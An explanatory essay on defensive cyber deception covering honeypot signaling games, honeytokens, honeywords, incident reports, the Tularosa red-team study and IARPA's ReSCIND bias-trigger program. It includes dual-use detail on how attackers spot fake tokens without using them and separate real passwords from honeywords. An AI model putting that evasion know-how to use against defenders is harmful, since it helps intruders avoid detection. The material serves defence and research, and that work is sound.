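Suppose a network has 50 real machines and 50 honeypots, the defender disguises the same fraction s of each kind, and the attacker gains 2 from attacking a real machine and loses 3 from attacking a honeypot. The machines labelled "normal" are then 50(1 − s) real ones and 50s honeypots, so the attacker expects to gain by attacking them if 2(1 − s) > 3s, or s < 0.4. The attacker expects to gain by attacking those labelled "honeypot" if 2s > 3(1 − s), or s > 0.6. The defender can therefore keep the attacker away from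 every machine by disguising between 40 and 60 percent of each kind. If the defender disguises a fraction x of real machines and a different fraction y of honeypots, the conditions for deterring attacks are 2(1 − x) ≤ 3y and 2x ≤ 3(1 − y). Giving every machine the same label also works, provided the attacker would not treat an unexpected label as a reason to attack.

Unlike the decoy formula, the game predicts a jump in the defender's total. With 39 honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and the total is −610 + 39 = −571. With 41, the attacker leaves and the total is 0. The jump in Pawlick and Zhu's example falls at the same place, between 40 and 41 percent. A company just below the threshold would gain a lot from two more honeypots, although the chance of an intruder touching one would barely change.

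The defender can also do better by committing to a strategy before the attacker moves. With 30 honeypots, the defender's total in equilibrium is −670. Suppose instead that the defender can commit in advance to labelling all 30 honeypots and 44 of the real machines "honeypot", and that the attacker knows this. The attacker would gain 88 and lose 90 by attacking that group, so they attack only the other 26 real machines, and the defender's total is −260. Pawlick and colleagues use the term "Stackelberg game" for a game in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. Without a binding commitment, the defender would be tempted to label the other 26 real machines "honeypot" as well, and an attacker who expected this would stop trusting the labels.

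Pawlick and Zhu also found that a defender can sometimes gain when attackers become better at detecting deception. For example, suppose 100 machines all carry the fixed label "normal" and 30 of them are honeypots. The attacker has a test that flags 27 of the honeypots but also 14 real machines by mistake. Skipping every flagged machine raises the attacker's score from 50 to 103. The defender's total also improves, from −670 to −557, because the mistakes spare 14 real machines.

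### What the assumption of a rational attacker adds

Because the game assumes a rational attacker, it can predict that the attacker will change their behavior when the defense changes. Rationality is a strong assumption, though, because the attacker has to know the share of honeypots, weigh gains against losses, and reason correctly about how the defender chose the labels.

Repeated experience can replace some of this reasoning. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) models two players who start without an equilibrium strategy, then update their beliefs and respond to each other's past moves. The paper proves that play converges to the defender's best equilibrium if the share of honeypots stays close to the optimal value. But an intruder who breaks into a company only once has little chance to learn this way.

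Some attackers don't respond to these incentives. A program that attacks every address it finds will keep going even if half the machines are honeypots. In the 50–50 network, the defender's total against it is −500 + 50 = −450, not the 0 the game predicts. The decoy formula still applies to this program, and the defender will certainly get an alarm.

An attacker may also be wrong about how many honeypots there are. If only 5 of the 100 machines are honeypots but the attacker believes that half are, they attack nothing and the defender scores 0 instead of −945. Cohen hoped to get this effect by having machines announce that they ran deceptive software. An attacker who wrongly believes there are few honeypots is not deterred, even when the company has paid for enough to deter someone who knew the true number.

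A defender who understands an attacker's mistakes can do better than the equilibrium. Suppose the attacker in the 50–50 network believes the labels. If the defender swaps every label, the attacker attacks all 50 honeypots and no real machines, and the defender scores +50. But if the attacker has guessed that the labels are swapped, they attack all 50 real machines and the defender scores −500. Labelling everything "honeypot" would score 0 against either attacker. With these payoffs, the defender should swap the labels only if at least 91 percent sure that the attacker believes the labels.

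## How honeytokens work and what they have caught

A honeytoken relies on the prediction that someone who steals a password or key will probably try it, which is a simpler prediction than the one behind the labels in the signaling game. For the honeytoken to work, using the fake must also leave a record that the administrator can see, and someone must read that record in time.

### From theft to alarm

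Suppose the pump company rents cloud storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programs that use the storage identify themselves with a key. The administrator uses a token service to get a key that AWS will accept as genuine but that gives access to nothing, and saves it on a laptop. The practical guide *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests putting such a key in a file that looks like an old backup of the real credentials file.

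An intruder copies the file to their own computer and asks AWS which account the key belongs to. AWS logs the request, along with the time and the network address it came from. The token service monitors that log and alerts the administrator, usually within minutes. The alert works even if the intruder has already left the company's network, because AWS keeps the log.

The thief may take much longer than that to try the key. In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked a working AWS key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and attackers began trying to use it "within minutes", according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. But automated programs constantly search GitHub for keys. A key on a private laptop, which those programs don't search, may go unused for weeks.

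A fake document like the pump company's false drawing contains a web address that appears nowhere else, often as the location of a tiny image. When the intruder opens the file, their software tries to fetch the image, and the token service emails the administrator the time and the network address of the computer that made the request. The alert takes seconds, but the intruder may not open the file until long after stealing it. If they open it on a computer with no internet connection, or in a program that blocks outside images, the administrator gets no alert. A variant puts a unique machine name in a fake settings file and sends an alert when the intruder's software merely looks up the name.

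A fake directory account can reveal an intruder before they try to log in to it. Most companies with Windows networks keep a directory, a central database of accounts and the services they run. An intruder with any employee's password can search it for more powerful accounts and request tickets to services. The directory server encrypts part of each ticket with a key made from the service account's password, so intruders collect these tickets and try to guess the passwords on their own computers.

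An administrator can create an account for a backup service that does not exist and give it a long random password. No employee has a reason to request a ticket for this account, so a single request is enough to raise an alarm. The company's own logs record the request, and monitoring software can alert the administrator within seconds or minutes. If the company doesn't collect those logs, or the intruder has switched off the monitoring, the administrator won't be alerted. Simple listings of all accounts should not trigger the alarm, because ordinary inventory software makes them too.

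Web addresses used as honeytokens cause the most false alarms, according to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, because people click on links and indexing programs follow every link they find. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reports in *Canary tokens* (2025) that a few employees set off tokens while looking around, before the company had announced them. Telling employees about the tokens reduces these false alarms but may warn a dishonest employee.

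### Honeywords

Well-run websites store a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. The site can't detect this because the thief does it on their own computers.

In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed hiding each real password among fakes called honeywords. The site stores k hashes for each account, one for the real password and the rest for honeywords. They recommended k = 20. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of each user's real password, such as 7 if the seventh is real.

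When someone logs in, the site compares the hash of what they typed with all 20. If nothing matches, the password is wrong. If the twelfth matches, the site sends the number 12 to the honeychecker, which compares it with the number of the real password. If the two differ, the honeychecker raises an alarm, because the user has never seen the honeywords and whoever typed one has probably stolen the file. A thief who also steals the honeychecker's numbers can avoid the honeywords, but the site is then no less secure than if it had never used them.

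Suppose the thief has worked out all 20 passwords for an account. If the fakes are as plausible as the real password, the thief has a 5 percent chance of picking the real one and a 95 percent chance of raising an alarm. Much less plausible fakes can still be useful. If each login by the thief has only a 25 percent chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, a thief who tries ten accounts will raise at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent.

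Making plausible fakes is difficult. Juels and Rivest give the example of a user whose password is "57\*flavors". If the site makes fakes by changing the digits, the thief has to choose between "42\*flavors", "57\*flavors" and "18\*flavors", which is hard unless they think of Heinz's slogan "57 Varieties". If the site changes the last three letters instead, the thief sees "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz", and the real password is obvious.

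The thief can do this systematically. For each password on the list, let R be the probability that a person would choose it divided by the probability that the site's program would generate it. If the program generates each fake independently of the real password, the chance that password j is real is

R_j / (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k).

If R is 1 for all 20 passwords, this gives 1/20. If it is 1 for the 19 fakes and 19 for the real password, the thief's chance rises to 19/38, or 50 percent. Juels and Rivest's example of a giveaway is "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a physics student might choose but a program would almost never produce. Thieves can use earlier leaks to estimate what people choose. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) warns that they can train models on leaked passwords to spot random strings and simple typing errors.

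A thief who knows something about the user can also pick out the real password more easily. One who knows that the user's dog is called Biscuit will pick "Biscuit2019" from almost any list. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, studied thieves who already have the same person's passwords from other sites. They found that no existing method of generating decoys kept both missed thefts and false alarms close to the ideal for passwords that people choose themselves.

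Making one error rarer makes the other more common. If the thief knows that the user chose "Biscuit2018" elsewhere, he can easily pick out "Biscuit2019" from fakes that look nothing like it. If the site instead uses "Biscuit" with other numbers as its fakes, someone who has tricked the user into revealing the real password can type similar ones to set off a false alarm that the password file has been stolen. With 19 honeywords that differ from the password only in two digits, each such attempt has a 19 percent chance of causing a false alarm. With three digits, the chance is about 2 percent. An attacker could easily disrupt a site that makes every user change their password after one alarm.

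Sites can more easily keep users from entering a honeyword by mistake. If the passwords on a list differ only in a three-digit ending, the site can choose endings that differ by multiples of 13. Mistyping one digit or swapping two neighboring digits then never turns the real password into a honeyword.

Passwords from a password manager can also make fakes easy to spot. If all of a user's known passwords have 20 characters and no symbols, the thief can discard every fake that doesn't fit. Huang and colleagues found that the site had to use the same password generator as the user to produce convincing fakes. The problem mainly affects sites that store passwords in recoverable form, since a thief can't realistically guess a long random password from its hash.

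If two sites store the same password among different honeywords, a thief who steals both files can also identify it by checking which password is on both lists. One of Juels and Rivest's solutions is for each site to add three random digits to the password the user proposes, and to make the honeywords by changing only those digits. The user has more to remember, but every version is equally plausible, even to someone who knows the user well.

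Most honeyword methods need a good model of how people choose passwords, which is different from a model of how an intruder thinks. The version with random digits needs neither model. Huang and colleagues tested honeywords on collections of compromised passwords. Such tests can measure how well a thief could tell the fakes from the real passwords, but not how many real thefts honeywords would expose.

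### Documented cases

Cliff Stoll, whose book *The Cuckoo's Egg* helped to start the field, used invented files to help trace an intruder at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. He discovered the intruder in 1986 while looking into a 75-cent error in the laboratory's computer accounts. Over months of watching, Stoll saw him search for military subjects, including the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program. In early 1987 Stoll created many official-looking documents about a fictitious computer network for the program. The intruder stayed connected long enough while reading them for telephone engineers to trace him to Hannover in West Germany.

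One of the files invited readers to request more documents by mail. Some months later, a man in Pittsburgh sent a letter asking about the fictitious project, which he could have learned of only through the intruder. The intruder, Markus Hess, had been selling what he found to the KGB, and a German court convicted him of espionage in 1990.

The files delayed Hess, and the letter showed that he was passing information to others. Stoll was already watching Hess, so the files played no part in detecting the intrusion. Stoll also knew from months of observation what Hess wanted to read, which few administrators know about an intruder.

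In January 2026 the security company Resecurity made a similar claim. A criminal group had announced on Telegram that it had "full access" to the company's systems, including its client list. According to BetaNews' *Resecurity says security breach was nothing more than hackers duped* (2026), Resecurity replied that it had noticed the group probing its services and set up a decoy account, and that the group had logged in to an imitation application with more than 28,000 fake consumer records and 190,000 fake payment records. This may be true, but Resecurity had an obvious reason to say that the group stole only fake data. Resecurity also said that it built the records from data that criminals had already leaked. That data may have included real people's details, and reusing them risks spreading them further.

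A 2025 incident at Grafana Labs gives clearer evidence of detection. On April 26 an attacker used a flaw in the company's automated programming tools to steal credentials from its GitHub account. The attacker then ran TruffleHog, a free program that finds keys and checks which ones work. When TruffleHog tried a fake AWS key, the security team received an immediate alert. Grafana Labs says the team contained the intrusion within minutes. The company had planted some tokens for its whole GitHub organization and others for individual code repositories, so the alert also helped show where the attacker had got in.

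Grafana Labs found no changes to its code and no access to customer data. The token probably shortened the incident, but the damage might have been small even without it. According to the company's *Grafana security update* (2025), the exposed credentials were inactive, and the attacker would have needed further access to exploit them.

The same company had a much worse incident a year later. On May 11, 2026, attackers stole credentials from it through a compromised software package. The company replaced the credentials it knew about but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) puts the start of the code theft on the afternoon of May 14. The attackers copied the entire codebase. The security team learned of the theft about 43 hours after it began, on the morning of May 16, when the attackers demanded a ransom. The company refused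 to pay.

The published timeline includes no alert from a canary token, although the company had said after the first incident that it was expanding their use. The attackers could copy code without trying the keys in it, so they may never have used a fake one. Alternatively, a token may have raised an alert that the timeline leaves out.

Few companies publish both a success and an apparent failure. A company whose tokens trigger no alert during an intrusion may never discover the intrusion, and if it does, it has little reason to mention the tokens. Many successes also stay secret because most organizations prefer not to reveal that they use deception. We therefore can't estimate from published cases how often honeytokens catch intruders. An estimate would require a count of all intrusions into organizations that use honeytokens, including those in which nobody touched one.

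These reports also include no comparison with similar attacks where honeytokens weren't used. Grafana Labs believes it would have taken longer to detect the 2025 attack without them, which is plausible, but nobody knows how much longer.

### Two million planted secrets

A larger experiment in 2026 used honeytokens to find out where data goes after it leaves a company. For *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026), the chief research officer of the security firm Dragos, put canary tokens in about two million prompts sent to AI models. Each token went to only one provider in only one request, so anyone who used it must have obtained it from that request (UA.News, *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*).

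The experiment ran from July to November and found signs of break-ins at three or more companies that run AI models for others. In the largest case, thieves took a couple of hundred fake AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many such companies, removed three of them and is adopting the same kind of test, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

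Use of a planted key is stronger evidence of theft than a visit to one of the web addresses that Moore also planted. Someone who uses a key from another person's prompt to look for stored passwords is almost certainly a thief. UA.News reports that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the addresses planted in more than half of the requests sent to its models. Those visits show that some system processed the addresses, possibly against the customer's privacy settings, but not that anyone meant to steal anything.

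Unlike readers of most incident reports, Moore knew how many secrets had been planted. But his results show only the minimum amount of theft, because a thief who copied prompts without trying the secrets in them would have left no trace.

### Recognizing a token without using it

Some attackers can tell that a key is fake without trying it, because free tokens from one service often share features that a program can check against a list. The scanner TruffleHog recognizes some free AWS tokens this way and never contacts AWS about them. If Grafana Labs had used those tokens in 2025, the attacker's scan would have raised no alarm. The company had tried free versions before switching to a paid service from Thinkst, which makes canary tokens.

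Thinkst's paid service offers what Grafana Labs calls "undetectable" tokens. TruffleHog didn't recognize them in that attack, but a future tool may. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests that companies facing skilled attackers run the token software on their own servers, so that their tokens lack the known features of the public service. Grafana Labs also advises using several types of token and giving them ordinary names, since an attacker can spot a key called "CANARY_TOKEN_AWS" without a special tool.

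Researchers have found similar giveaways in whole honeypots, but a honeytoken has less to imitate. A fake server has to respond convincingly to whatever an intruder types, while a fake key only has to look like a real one until someone tries it. An intruder who can't tell fake keys from real ones has to leave every stolen key unused or risk setting off an alarm.

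## Controlled experiments with decoys and professional red teamers

Controlled experiments compare attacks on similar networks with and without deception, a comparison that incident reports lack. Fred Cohen, who wrote the Deception ToolKit, ran such experiments with four colleagues in 2001. Student teams attacked computers with deceptions switched on or off, and Cohen's group reported that the teams facing deceptions spent time on false targets and made less progress. But students may be easier to fool than professional attackers.

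The Tularosa study used professional red teamers. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues described its design in *The Tularosa Study* and wrote that they knew of no larger study of such professionals. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) published the main results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

### How the Tularosa study worked

The researchers hired 139 red teamers from American companies and tested them in 17 sessions over 14 months. Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows machines, 25 Linux machines and 130 user accounts. The researchers asked them to act as a hostile group that already had a foothold in the network and wanted to learn as much as possible about it. Participants chose their own targets and reported their findings by chat to a fictitious team of colleagues.

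The researchers added 50 decoys to the network for about half the participants. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, and some appeared to have serious flaws, but every attack on them failed. About half the participants, some with decoys and some without, read an extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network." This made four groups.

The analysis leaves out 16 people. Five were in the first session, where data collection failed, ten were in another session that started late, and one did not meet the selection criteria.

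| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files taken, total | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |
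| Minutes to first decoy alert, average | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

The researchers deliberately left several real machines vulnerable to EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing that was fairly new at the time.

### What the decoys achieved

The clearest result is that all 60 participants who had decoys on their network set off a decoy alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. Under similar conditions, the share of similar attackers who would not do so is probably below 5 percent. The counting formula also predicts this result, because half the machines were fake and participants ran scanning programs that touched decoys thousands of times.

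They also had little reason to be careful, because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alert had no consequences. They had one day, whereas over half said their usual jobs last a week or more. A real intruder with months to spare might scan much less. The study therefore shows that decoys detect hurried professionals very reliably, but not how often decoys detect patient ones.

Decoys also seem to have slowed the attackers down. Participants without decoys aimed commands at an average of 32.0 real machines, compared with 22.8 for those with decoys. Thirteen of the 63 people without decoys took valuable files, compared with six of the 60 with them. A test comparing the number of files each person took gave a p-value of .055, meaning that if decoys made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 5.5 percent of the time. Comparing only how many people took files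 gives a p-value of about .10.

### More targets or changed beliefs

Participants with decoys had 100 machines to examine in a day instead of 50, so they might have made less progress even if the decoys had deceived nobody. In her 2022 article, Ferguson-Walter explains that the researchers considered replacing half the real machines with decoys, which would have kept the total at 50. They added decoys instead because companies do so in practice, and because every participant could then attack the same real machines. That was a sensible way to measure what a company gains by adding decoys, but the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of deception from the effect of having more targets.

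If participants had a fixed amount of effort and spread it evenly over 100 machines, half of them decoys, the real machines would receive half as much as they would without decoys. Most of the actual reductions were smaller. Data sent to real machines fell by 25 percent, and the number of real machines that participants aimed commands at fell by 29 percent, while detected EternalBlue attacks on real machines fell by 52 percent. Decoys received only 35 percent of the packets, although real machines may attract more traffic simply because they respond. The number of targets alone can explain all of these results.

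Successful exploits fell by more, from an average of about 6.8 to 2.1, or roughly 69 percent, possibly because participants wasted time retrying attacks that could never work. Screen recordings of the group with decoys and no warning showed 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits what some participants wrote. One was frustrated that several machines seemed vulnerable to attacks that kept failing.

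These people persisted because they falsely believed that the machines were real, so the decoys did more than add to the number of targets. But their persistence may have been rational, because exploits often fail on real machines too. A patched server that looks vulnerable in a scan would also waste their time. To separate the effect of decoys from the effect of extra targets, researchers would need another group whose network had 50 extra real machines that nobody could break into.

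The pilot study gives stronger evidence that decoys can attract attackers. A three-person red team attacked a working research network without knowing about its decoys. The decoys made up 19 percent of the machines in that part of the network but received 83 percent of the team's exploits. The team concentrated on the machines that looked most vulnerable, which at the time were those running Windows XP. A defender can predict this by knowing that attackers want easy targets, without knowing about any bias in their thinking. Because the study had only one team, the 83 percent could be far from typical.

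Participants in the main study also described how they felt. Ferguson-Walter's thesis, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (2020), reports that both decoys and warnings increased confusion. Frustration did not differ between the groups on the first day. On the second day, the researchers added decoys for the group that had received neither decoys nor a warning, and removed decoys and warnings for everyone else. Frustration then rose in the group that gained decoys, compared with the other three. This suggests that decoys affect how attackers feel, but not that the feelings caused their failures, because repeated failure is likely to frustrate attackers by itself.

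### Why telling attackers did not weaken the decoys

The warning is a better test of psychology because it changed what participants knew without changing the machines. On networks without decoys, it had no statistically significant effect. Warned participants reported an average of 4.8 successful exploits, compared with 8.4 for the unwarned group, but individuals varied so much that the difference could be chance. Some participants blamed deceptions that did not exist. One complained that the network "was filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day going down rabbit holes.

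The warning may have been too weak to test the idea properly. The researchers rated each participant's belief in deception from 1 to 5. Decoys raised the average rating from 2.19 to 3.60. The warning raised it from 2.58 to 3.21, an increase that was not statistically significant. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also suspect that the simulated network was too tidy. A working company network has odd settings and unexplained errors that a suspicious intruder could mistake for traps.

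On networks with decoys, warned participants chose an average of 3.4 decoys as targets in their main attack program, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants. They also set off the first decoy alert about nine minutes earlier. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if the warning had helped them avoid decoys.

The warning told participants that some machines might be fake but gave them no way to tell which. To investigate a suspicious machine, they had to contact it, and any contact with a decoy raises an alert. Searching for the deception also took time away from the real machines. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys. That person also mistook several real machines for fakes, and wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

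Details about a decoy system can be much more useful to an attacker than knowing that decoys exist. When the pilot team learned that there were decoys, they avoided Windows XP machines and attacked Windows 7 machines instead, although the network had real and fake machines of both kinds. They could avoid setting off alerts only after reading the decoy system's user guide. A company can probably admit that it uses decoys without losing much, as long as it keeps secret which product it uses and where the decoys are.

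Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also suggest that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among people who received no warning, those who faced decoys reported 73 percent fewer successful exploits than those who did not. The reduction was 60 percent among people who were warned, so on this measure the warning did not strengthen the decoys' effect.

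The researchers also interpret the results in a way that makes their hypothesis hard to refute. They treat the warned group's earlier first alert as a benefit to the defender, but they could have treated a later alert as a useful delay. Half as many warned participants as unwarned ones tried to log in to a decoy, which the researchers take as a sign that the warned participants made less progress. It could also mean that some of them had become better at avoiding decoys. In her thesis, Ferguson-Walter acknowledges this explanation but rejects it, partly because warned participants misidentified more machines.

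### Checking the analysis

Several statistics in the 2021 paper are inconsistent with one another. We can check a p-value by recalculating it from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which are 1 for a comparison of two groups and 3 for a comparison of four.

| Outcome | Printed statistic | Printed p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a stolen administrator account | 4.48 (two groups) | .0034 | .034 |
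| Real machines that participants aimed commands at | 4.58 (two groups) | below .01 | .032 |
| Successful exploits reported | 6.48 (four groups) | .011 | .090 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected | 7.07 (four groups) | .014 | .070 |

The first two results are still below the usual .05 threshold but are much less impressive. For successful exploits, a p-value of .011 would be correct for a comparison of two groups, so the researchers probably compared networks with and without decoys and misprinted the degrees of freedom. For EternalBlue attacks, the thesis lists .0697 as the test statistic and .014 as the p-value, but .0697 is exactly the p-value for a statistic of 7.07 with four groups. The four groups therefore seem not to have differed significantly, and the .014 probably comes from a separate comparison of networks with and without decoys.

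Some of the averages also conflict. The two groups with decoys reported averages of 2.3 and 1.9 successful exploits, but the paper gives their combined average as 1.4, lower than either. The group with decoys and no warning has an average of 12,090 decoy alerts of all kinds but 12,677 of one kind alone.

The researchers removed extreme values, which may explain these conflicts if they removed different people for different measures. The removal was also unnecessary for most of their tests, which use only the order of the values, so an extreme value counts simply as the highest. Extreme values may also be part of the effect. Some participants set off more than 1,000 login alerts on decoys, and defenders want attackers to waste effort in this way.

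The command counts have a similar problem. The paper reports that 710 commands named a decoy, or 52 percent of all commands containing a machine's address. But if 60 people targeted an average of 22.8 real machines each, there should be at least 1,367 commands aimed at real machines, unless people often named several machines in one command. Decoys would then have received at most 34 percent of the total. The 52 percent seems to come from dividing 710 by 1,367, which would be correct only if the 1,367 already included the commands aimed at decoys.

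Ferguson-Walter's 2022 article also overstates one result, reporting a 65 percent decrease in successful EternalBlue attacks when decoys were present. In the earlier paper, success messages fell from 5.3 to 3.4 per person, a decrease of 35 percent, to 65 percent of the level without decoys. That difference was not statistically significant either.

Comparing the paper with the thesis shows how much the results depend on the way researchers label the data. The difference in successful exploits between people with and without decoys has a p-value of .076 in the thesis and .011 in the paper. The thesis also reports that nine people with decoys and nine without claimed a success with EternalBlue. In the thesis, people with both decoys and a warning were significantly less likely to describe their day as a failure than people with neither, but in the later paper the figures for these two groups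 are almost the same, at 24 and 27 percent.

The thesis also suggests that decoys work partly by adding targets. Participants with decoys set off more alerts in an ordinary intrusion detection system, but when Ferguson-Walter divided the alerts by the number of packets each person sent, she found no significant difference between the groups. Participants with decoys were easier to detect because they produced more traffic, much of it from scanning twice as many machines.

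The researchers tested many outcomes but left most of the non-significant comparisons out of the paper for lack of space. They mention that decoys made no significant difference to the number of vulnerabilities participants found or the number of failed exploits they reported. Seven of the published outcomes compare networks with and without decoys, and after the corrections above their p-values range from .011 to .055. The simplest adjustment for seven tests requires a p-value below .05/7, or about .007, and none of the seven is that low. This adjustment is strict when outcomes are closely related, as these are. All seven differences are in the same direction, though partly because they describe the same people.

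The researchers tried to put everyone in a session in the same group so that participants wouldn't learn about the other conditions. After exclusions, only 15 sessions remained, or about four per group. The sessions took place over 14 months, during which red teamers may have become more familiar with EternalBlue, so some of the differences between groups may come from differences between sessions. The published tests treat all participants as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

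I still expect decoys to hinder attackers, because the results consistently point that way and the counting argument gives a good reason why they would. The size of the effect is much less certain.

The thesis also counts signs of cognitive bias in participants' reports. The totals range from 9 in the group with neither decoys nor a warning to 60 in the group with both. But one person did the labelling, and the rules counted any attack on a decoy as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants without decoys could not make that error, and Ferguson-Walter says the labelling rules largely explain the difference. Later experiments tested biases more directly by planting items meant to trigger them.

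In *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, Senft (2023) re-examined the network traffic from the study. Exploratory analysis can reveal patterns, but researchers would need new participants to confirm them.

### Evidence from other designs

In the Moonraker study, which Temmie Shade and colleagues published in 2020, software on the participants' machines intercepted certain commands and returned false output. The participants were computer specialists who did not know about this deception, and they had to complete six kinds of attack step in order. According to Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, significantly fewer people finished the task when the deception was on, and those who did took longer. Participants facing the deception also reported more confusion and spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines.

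These results support the finding that deception slows attackers down, and a larger number of machines is a less likely explanation for them. But they do not show that the participants' beliefs slowed them down. Someone who realized that a command had returned false output would still have to find another way to get the true output.

Honeyquest, a 2024 study by Mario Kahlhofer and colleagues, used a questionnaire instead of a network. Its 47 participants looked at material such as file listings and web traffic, and marked what they would attack and what they thought was a trap. The questions covered 25 deception techniques and 19 true security risks. When deceptive items were present, participants were about 22 percent less likely to find a true risk. For example, participants who would otherwise have found half the risks would find 39 percent.

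The effect in Honeyquest must come from what participants noticed and chose, because none of them lost hours to failed exploits or slow scans. A tempting decoy may have drawn their attention away from the real risk, but a second real risk might have done the same.

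## Experiments that try to trigger attackers' cognitive biases

Attackers in the Tularosa and Honeyquest studies wasted effort on fakes, but an unbiased person who could not tell real from fake would have wasted some too. Other researchers plant a trigger, an item meant to bring out a particular cognitive bias, so that the attacker makes a mistake the defender has predicted. To show that this works, they need evidence that attackers behave differently when the trigger is there and that the bias causes the difference.

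The idea comes partly from human factors, the science of designing equipment that people can use easily. A good control panel, for example, has clear labels and shows at once whether a command has worked. In 2018 Robert Gutzwiller, Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues proposed reversing such rules to make an attacker's work harder and more error-prone, an approach they called oppositional human factors. The pump company could give its servers almost identical names, or delay its replies so that an intruder can't tell a slow command from a failed one. It could do this only in parts of the network that its own employees never use, because they would be just as frustrated.

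Confusing names and slow replies should hinder almost anyone, since everyone has limited memory and patience, but exploiting a bias requires predicting more specifically how the attacker will reason. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier projects that encouraged researchers to try this. Gutzwiller and colleagues looked for signs of bias in the Tularosa data, and Johnson and colleagues collected expert opinions on which biases attackers were likely to have. Neither project tested whether a defender can deliberately trigger a bias.

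### The ReSCIND program

In April 2023 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a program called ReSCIND. Its manager, Ferguson-Walter, told CyberScoop that the program was "flipping the table to make the human factor the weakest link in cyberattacks".

IARPA's call for proposals, *Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses (ReSCIND) Program* (2023), defines a cognitive vulnerability as any bias, mental limit, emotional state or physiological weakness that can make an attacker less effective. Each team had to build triggers and sensors. Sensors are programs that use ordinary security data to estimate how susceptible an attacker is to a bias. Teams also had to study loss aversion, representativeness bias and at least three other vulnerabilities of their choice. Representativeness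 bias means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar pattern, while ignoring how common it is.

| Phase | Length | What the teams have to do | Minimum effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Find biases that matter in cyber attacks, and build triggers and sensors for them | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15 months | Combine triggers and sensors into defenses for the early and late stages of an attack | 0.5 |
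| 3 | 12 months | Build software that chooses among these defenses automatically, and models that predict attackers' behavior | 0.7 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If attackers average 100 minutes on a task, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, a d of 0.3 is a delay of 12 minutes and a d of 0.7 is a delay of 28 minutes.

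In the second phase, independent testers measure seven outcomes, including how many goals attackers complete, how long they take and how soon an alarm reveals them. The target for each outcome is a 50 percent change compared with a network that has only traditional defenses. Each defense must meet at least one target, and each team's collection of defenses must meet all seven.

A planted password may waste attackers' time because it exploits a bias or simply because it is a decoy. Comparing a network that contains one with a network that has neither bias triggers nor decoys can't show which explanation is right. IARPA ruled out technologies that rely solely on deception, but a bias trigger can meet its targets without outperforming an ordinary decoy.

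Washington Technology's *IARPA makes awards in 4-year effort studying hacker psychology* (2024) reported the first contracts in February 2024. IARPA's *ReSCIND* lists the lead contractors as Charles River Analytics, GrammaTech, Peraton Labs, Raytheon Technologies Research Center and SRI International. If the program has kept to its original schedule, which began in November 2023, the third phase began in August 2026 and will end around July 2027. The experiments described below are from the first phase, when Raytheon's and SRI's teams ran the tests themselves, before the independent testing of the second phase.

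### GAMBiT's five planted items

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Raytheon's GAMBiT team planted triggers in a simulated small-business network. The table lists the five triggers that participants found most often.

| Bias | The error | Planted item | Found it | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Minding a loss more than one values an equal gain | A note with login details that offer a quick but risky alternative to a slower attack | 17 | 12 |
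| Base-rate neglect | Judging from a striking detail and ignoring how common something is | Accounts ending in "-adm" that look like administrators' accounts but have no special powers | 13 | 9 |
| Confirmation bias | Sticking to a belief and discounting evidence against it | An altered command that closes the attacker's session | 14 | 8 |
| Sunk cost fallacy | Carrying on because of effort already spent | A password-protected file of little value | 18 | 10 |
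| Availability bias | Favoring whatever comes to mind most easily | Files with eye-catching names | 10 | 6 |

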